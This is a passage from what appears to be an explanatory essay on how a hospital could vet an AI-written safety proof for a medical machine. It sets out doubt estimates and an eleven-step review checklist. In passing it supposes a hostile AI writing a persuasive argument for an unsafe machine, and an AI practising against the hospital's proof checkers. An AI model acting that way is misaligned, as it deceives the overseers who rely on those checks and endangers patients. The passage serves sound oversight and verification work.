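An unchecked argument written by an AI depends on the specification and the model as much as the proof does, and any of its steps may also be wrong. If the hospital estimated a 20% chance of a mistake in those steps, its total doubt would be about 27% instead of 7.1%. If the AI were hostile, the hospital should give the argument almost no weight, because the AI could write an equally persuasive one for an unsafe machine.

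The checked proof is therefore the best evidence about the controller's logic, but tests and expert review are better evidence about the specification and the model. Rushby recommends thorough testing even for fully verified software, both as separate evidence and as a check on the proof's assumptions.

### The order of examination

A careful person would start with what the proof claims, because checking a proof of the wrong statement is wasted work, and leave the slow physical tests until later. For the hospital, the steps would be:

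1. Read the specification and every definition it uses, and stop if nobody can explain in plain words what it rules out.
2. Test the specification on past accidents and on the worst controller it allows, and stop if it permits harm that the proof was supposed to prevent.
3. Ask for a modelled run in which the filter is out, and stop if the assumptions allow none.
4. Compare the program in the proof with the one on the machine, and stop if they differ at all.
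5. List the axioms, and stop if the proof uses any that the hospital hasn't approved.
6. Recheck the exported proof on a clean computer with up-to-date checkers, and stop if any of them rejects it and nobody can explain why.
7. Find out how the AI searched for the proof, and stop if it could practise against every checker the hospital used.
8. Compare the system model with the machine, and stop if the machine does anything relevant that the model doesn't allow.
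9. Test the complete machine in realistic conditions, and stop if it reaches the forbidden state even once.
10. Ask what would happen if the proof were wrong, and stop if nothing else would prevent a patient's death.
11. Repeat the relevant steps after any change to the machine or repair to a checker, and stop using the machine if the proof no longer passes.
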